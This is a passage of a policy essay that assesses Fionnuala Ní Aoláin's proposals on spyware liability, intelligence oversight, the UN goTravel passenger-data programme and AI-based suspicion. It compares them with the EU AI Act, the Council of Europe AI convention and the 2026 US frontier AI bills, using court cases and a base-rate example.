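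Bromley and Maletta disagree with Ní Aoláin more directly about American sanctions. The US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, which restricted American companies from supplying it. Ní Aoláin expected little from this, because a vendor can find goods and expertise elsewhere. Bromley and Maletta report that observers widely credit US controls and sanctions with a significant effect on the companies they target. NSO's repeated efforts to get off the list suggest that those observers are right. The Trump administration rejected one such effort in May 2025, and The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described the company as blacklisted in June 2026. The United States also has something close to the purchasing rule missing from Ní Aoláin's draft. A presidential order of March 2023 restricts federal agencies from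 buying commercial spyware that poses a security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments.

Ní Aoláin welcomed the European Commission's 2022 proposal for a directive that would make large companies carry out human rights due diligence and let victims claim damages. The EU adopted a version in 2024, then cut it back before companies had to comply. The amended directive applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, far larger than a typical spyware vendor, and no longer contains an EU-wide rule on civil liability. It mainly covers suppliers and does not make a company responsible for how a customer uses the finished product.

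Courts have done more, at least for one very large company. Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in California over attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. The court found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury then awarded $167 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the judge found this excessive but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users again. The award went to WhatsApp for the misuse of its systems, so it did not compensate the people whose phones NSO's customers had attacked.

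Meta went back to court in June 2026, accusing NSO of breaking the order with new phishing messages. In October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She ruled that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave. According to Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, Meta had withheld the markers it used to link 23 accounts to NSO because revealing them would have exposed its detection methods.

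If Meta's security engineers cannot prove who sent a malicious link without revealing their methods, a journalist has little chance of proving it. The reversed burden would not have solved this problem, because the dispute was about whether NSO was behind the accounts, and under commitment 6 the claimant still has to connect the company's product to the abuse. "Likely" is an easier standard to meet than "clear and convincing", but the identifier that commitment 1 requires in every product would help more.

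Individual victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Journalists and other staff at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in the same federal district after Pegasus attacks on them. An appeals court overturned an earlier dismissal of their case, but the district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute represents the journalists, who plan to appeal. Commitment 6 would let them sue NSO in Israel only if Israel had signed the treaty.

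## Independent oversight, and how her proposals compare with AI laws

The El Faro journalists could sue because they knew someone had attacked their phones. Most people watched by an intelligence agency never find out, so they never complain. Ní Aoláin therefore wants inspectors who can examine an agency's systems without waiting for a victim to come forward. She also wants AI laws to cover security agencies, which the main European texts largely leave out.

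### What an inspector could see

An oversight body that sees only what an agency sends it will mostly learn of violations that the agency has already noticed. Ní Aoláin asks states to fund oversight properly, hire people who understand the technology and let them into the systems that intelligence officers use. She argues that governments cannot justify austerity in oversight while their agencies adopt machine learning and automated network operations. Her 2023 report lists the inspectors' powers with little explanation of what each would reveal, but the uses are fairly clear:

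- Direct access to operational systems allows unannounced inspections and random or partly automated checks. An inspector might find 430 database searches where the agency had reported 400.
- Access to stored data lets an inspector look for filtering errors, such as calls to lawyers that the software should have removed.
- Checks on data minimisation, the rule that an agency keeps only what it needs, would turn up files that officers should have deleted.
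- Audit trails record who searched for whom, and when. One officer's repeated searches for a former partner would stand out there, even if each search looked ordinary.
- Alerts and log reviews cover data that go to foreign agencies. An alert tells the inspector about a transfer, and the log shows whether it stayed within the rules.

An agency loses control of data once it shares them with a foreign partner, and its inspectors cannot search the partner's computers. An alert is therefore most useful before the data are shared, though Ní Aoláin does not specify when it should be sent. She would also suspend intelligence sharing with agencies that show a consistent pattern of human rights violations.

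She commends the Danish and Swedish oversight bodies for good practice in this area. However, in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to privacy, partly because Swedish law did not require officials to consider privacy before sending intercepted material abroad. Without that requirement, even a diligent inspector can do little about a transfer that disregards privacy but is otherwise legal.

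The Dutch oversight committee already has direct access to the Dutch services' systems, so the added risk of leaks, which agencies can object to, seems manageable. A harder problem is that agencies often share intelligence on condition that the recipient shows it to nobody else, and some treat their own inspectors as outsiders. Ní Aoláin's recommendations do not address this condition, and they do not give inspectors the power to stop an operation or order an agency to delete data. An inspector who found the 30 unreported searches could expose them, but the agency could carry on until a minister or a court intervened.

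### The UN travel-data programme

Ní Aoláin wants similar scrutiny of the UN itself. Her 2023 report asks the Secretary-General to begin an internal inspection or an independent external audit of the Countering Terrorist Travel Programme, which the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) launched in 2019. The programme helps governments collect the air passenger data that resolution 2396 requires them to collect. It also supplies goTravel, software that passes the data from airlines to a national passenger information unit and is free for the first two years.

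In October 2023, Ní Aoláin returned to the goTravel programme in a longer text, her *Position Paper of the Special Rapporteur* (2023). Some of the programme's data come from passports, and officials can compare them with a watch list. The rest come from bookings and can show who paid, who travelled together and how much luggage they took. National units can search all the data for "risk indicators" they choose themselves, to find people whom nobody yet suspects. By that October, Norway and Botswana had fully adopted goTravel and another 65 states were in negotiation, including Sudan, whose government was under a UN arms embargo.

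Her main objection is that once the UN has delivered the software, it cannot see the data, learn which indicators a government applies or check that the government deletes the data on time. The programme also has no obvious way to withdraw support from a government that abuses the software, and recipients sign undertakings that the UN cannot enforce. Under draft commitment 4, a spyware company could not rely on such assurances alone, so the UN was meeting a lower standard than the one she proposed for NSO Group.

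Ní Aoláin is less strict about the UN's goTravel software than about spyware on one point. She notes that goTravel has no kill switch to block suspicious requests, but finds this unsurprising because deciding what to flag would be "extremely complicated". Six months earlier, she had proposed making such a mechanism compulsory for spyware, where the decision is at least as hard.

According to UNOCT's *goTravel*, a web page on the software's human rights features, reviewers can check the justifications, matches and requests in the system, which deletes data after five years by default. National units mask names after six months but can unmask them. No UN agency has access, so any reviewer has to come from the state that runs the system. The records could expose abuse in a country with the kind of inspectors Ní Aoláin describes, but most of the governments that worry her have no similar inspectors.

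In October 2023 she asked the UN to pause the programme until it had been independently reviewed. Governments would still be bound by resolution 2396 during a pause, and could buy a commercial system with no deletion date instead. This is a reason for the UN to keep offering software, but not to almost everyone. UN policy forbids support where there are substantial grounds to expect grave violations, yet the prospective recipients included Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and Tajikistan. UN officials often assessed candidates by videoconference, using the governments' own answers.

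No audit of the kind she requested appears to have taken place. Allan, Khan and Cullis (2023), in *Mid-Term Independent Joint Evaluation United Nations Countering Terrorist Travel Programme*, reviewed the programme in the same month as her first call, but they had stopped collecting evidence in October 2022. Two of the UN offices that run the programme managed the evaluation. The evaluators made neither of their two planned field visits and relied on interviews, a survey and documents.

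Ní Aoláin complains that this evaluation endorsed the programme "without reservation", which is a little unfair because the team included a human rights expert and recommended more human rights training. The programme's managers replied that they were also assessing how to monitor compliance after delivery. Still, a review is hardly an independent audit when offices commission it to assess their own work.

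The UN's internal watchdog, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), came closer. Its *Evaluation of the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism* (2025) covers UNOCT's work from 2020 to 2024. In the summary, OIOS criticises UNOCT for focusing too much on its own assistance to states and too little on coordinating other UN bodies, but mentions neither the travel programme nor human rights.

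The campaign blog Papers, Please! (2025) complained that the UN had done little about her recommendations. The travel programme was evidently still running in April 2026, when World Border Congress' *UNOCT/CT Workshop* listed its staff as speakers in a session on passenger data and human rights law. Two months later, Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Incremental Reform*, found that UN counter-terrorism bodies often treat human rights risk assessments as "procedural hurdles" and face few consequences for going ahead despite clear risks. They drew on consultations with more than 100 people from governments, campaign groups and the UN. Their criticism covers the whole UN counter-terrorism system, but it fits what Ní Aoláin found in the travel programme.

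### Why a computer's match is not reasonable suspicion

UNOCT expected later versions of goTravel to use machine learning to identify people who had not previously been suspected. Ní Aoláin objects to AI assessments that trigger searches, questioning, arrests or closer surveillance. She argues that an assessment alone should not amount to reasonable suspicion, because it is inherently probabilistic.

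The extreme rarity of terrorists is a better argument than that reason, which would also rule out witness identifications. Police may act on those, though they too are only probably right. The European Court of Human Rights requires facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed an offence, which is well short of certainty.

Suppose a hypothetical system screens 10 million passengers, of whom 100 are travelling to prepare an attack. It flags 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so a flagged passenger has roughly a 1% chance of being a terrorist. For that chance to reach a half, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent passenger in 100,000.

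These numbers are probably too optimistic. Ní Aoláin points out that developers have very few terrorists' records from which to train such a system, and that terrorists can change their behaviour to avoid detection. She knew of no formal review of goTravel's accuracy. She is less careful with her own statistics. She cites an estimated 0.1% success rate for German profiling and concludes that 99.9% of all air travellers faced unnecessary extra screening. If the rate refers to flagged passengers, it doesn't show how many passengers the system flagged.

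She also quotes a researcher's view that such profiling has "no predictive value", which goes too far. In the example, the flag raises the chance that a passenger is a terrorist from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. That could justify a second look at a passport, but hardly an arrest. Further evidence can raise the chance much more. If half of the flagged terrorists and one in 1,000 of the flagged innocents had been in contact with a known recruiter, the flagged passengers with such contact would include about 50 terrorists and ten innocent people. Ní Aoláin's rule allows officers to combine evidence in this way, because she objects only to relying on the assessment alone.

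The additional fact has to be independent of the flag. If a stranger paid for someone's ticket, an officer may treat that as confirmation when the software has already counted it. If the software cannot show why it flagged someone, neither the officer nor a judge can tell whether it had already counted the additional fact. Ní Aoláin also points out that unexplained money and odd travel plans fit people who are fleeing persecution or domestic abuse.

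EU law already partly matches her position. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that authorities may not use self-learning systems to assess passenger records, because it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act still allows software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. This is very close to what Ní Aoláin wants, except that the ban does not cover intelligence services that use such predictive systems exclusively for national security.

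### National security exemptions in the European texts

Ní Aoláin objected to this exemption in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. In the body of her report, she would accept exemptions that are proportionate and consistent with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but in her recommendations she asks the EU to remove the national security exclusions. She also wanted the Act to cover military and dual-use systems, and legislators to hold the EU's police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex, to the Charter. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting its own AI convention at the time. She argued that leaving out national defence would make the convention irrelevant to the region's most important human rights concerns.

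Legislators mostly did the opposite of what she proposed. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. It does cover products that the police also use, and systems that Europol and Frontex use. This coverage partly matches what she asked for, though nothing shows that her report led to it. The detailed duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for policing and border systems.

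The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It excludes national defence entirely, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law, so the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality still apply, but states can avoid the convention's requirements for risk assessment, documentation and remedies. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including three by Council members, to take effect.

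Governments can reasonably argue that the EU and the Council of Europe have limited legal power over security and defence. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its remit. The statute is a serious obstacle to Ní Aoláin's demand that the convention cover defence. The argument based on the EU treaties is weaker, because the Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (2020) that EU law applies when a government orders telecoms companies to hand over data for national security. By the same reasoning, the EU could probably regulate companies that sell AI to intelligence agencies, even if it cannot regulate the agencies themselves.

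The other argument for the exemption is that publishing what an agency's software looks for would help the people the agency is trying to find. But the exemption removes oversight as well as public disclosure, and Ní Aoláin's inspectors could examine the software without publishing anything. Nor does confidentiality require an exemption, since the AI Act places police and migration systems in a non-public part of the EU's register.

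For example, a vendor that sells a face-matching product to the police has to document its accuracy and build in automatic logs once the high-risk duties apply. If the vendor makes a version solely for the domestic intelligence service, the Act imposes neither duty, even if both versions are used on the same street.

### How the US frontier bills differ

The US bills of 2026 concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news publication Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

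| | Ní Aoláin's proposals | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | US frontier bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove safety | Spyware vendors, before a sale | Providers of high-risk systems, mostly by self-assessment | No fixed burden, but states must ensure risk assessment | Developers face government evaluations |
| Prohibited uses | Autonomous weapons and spyware without her four features | Include crime prediction from profiling alone and most live facial recognition by police | None listed, but states must consider bans | The government could block dangerous models |
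| Logging and other evidence | Uneditable spyware logs and audit trails open to inspectors | Automatic logs for high-risk systems | Documentation, with no specific logging rule | Model evaluations; under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside companies |
| Prior approval | Export licences, but no general product licence | Rare, though police need authorisation for live facial recognition | None required | The MONITOR Act would require it before an advanced model's release |
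| Liability | Victims could sue spyware vendors | Fines, but no right to damages under the Act | States must provide effective remedies | The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Security exemptions | None in the draft commitments | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Defence excluded, national security optional | Main target is the developer, not an agency using the model |

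The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside AI companies, much as Ní Aoláin would let inspectors into intelligence services' systems. Both measures would let outsiders check an organisation's claims for themselves. The MONITOR Act and her third draft commitment both apply before a product reaches its users, although the bill gives the decision to a regulator and she leaves it to the vendor. These similarities are not evidence that she influenced the bills.

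The aims differ more. Ní Aoláin is mainly concerned with governments that abuse a tool and the companies that supply it, whereas the frontier bills also deal with dangerous capabilities and with models that act in ways nobody intended. If spyware that helps an interior ministry track journalists works as its makers intended, liability for unintended actions would not help the journalists. A test for dangerous capabilities could also miss the problem, but her draft would let the journalists sue the vendor. Her proposals are much weaker against a model that escapes its operator's control, because neither her spyware log nor her due diligence rules would test how the model behaves on its own.
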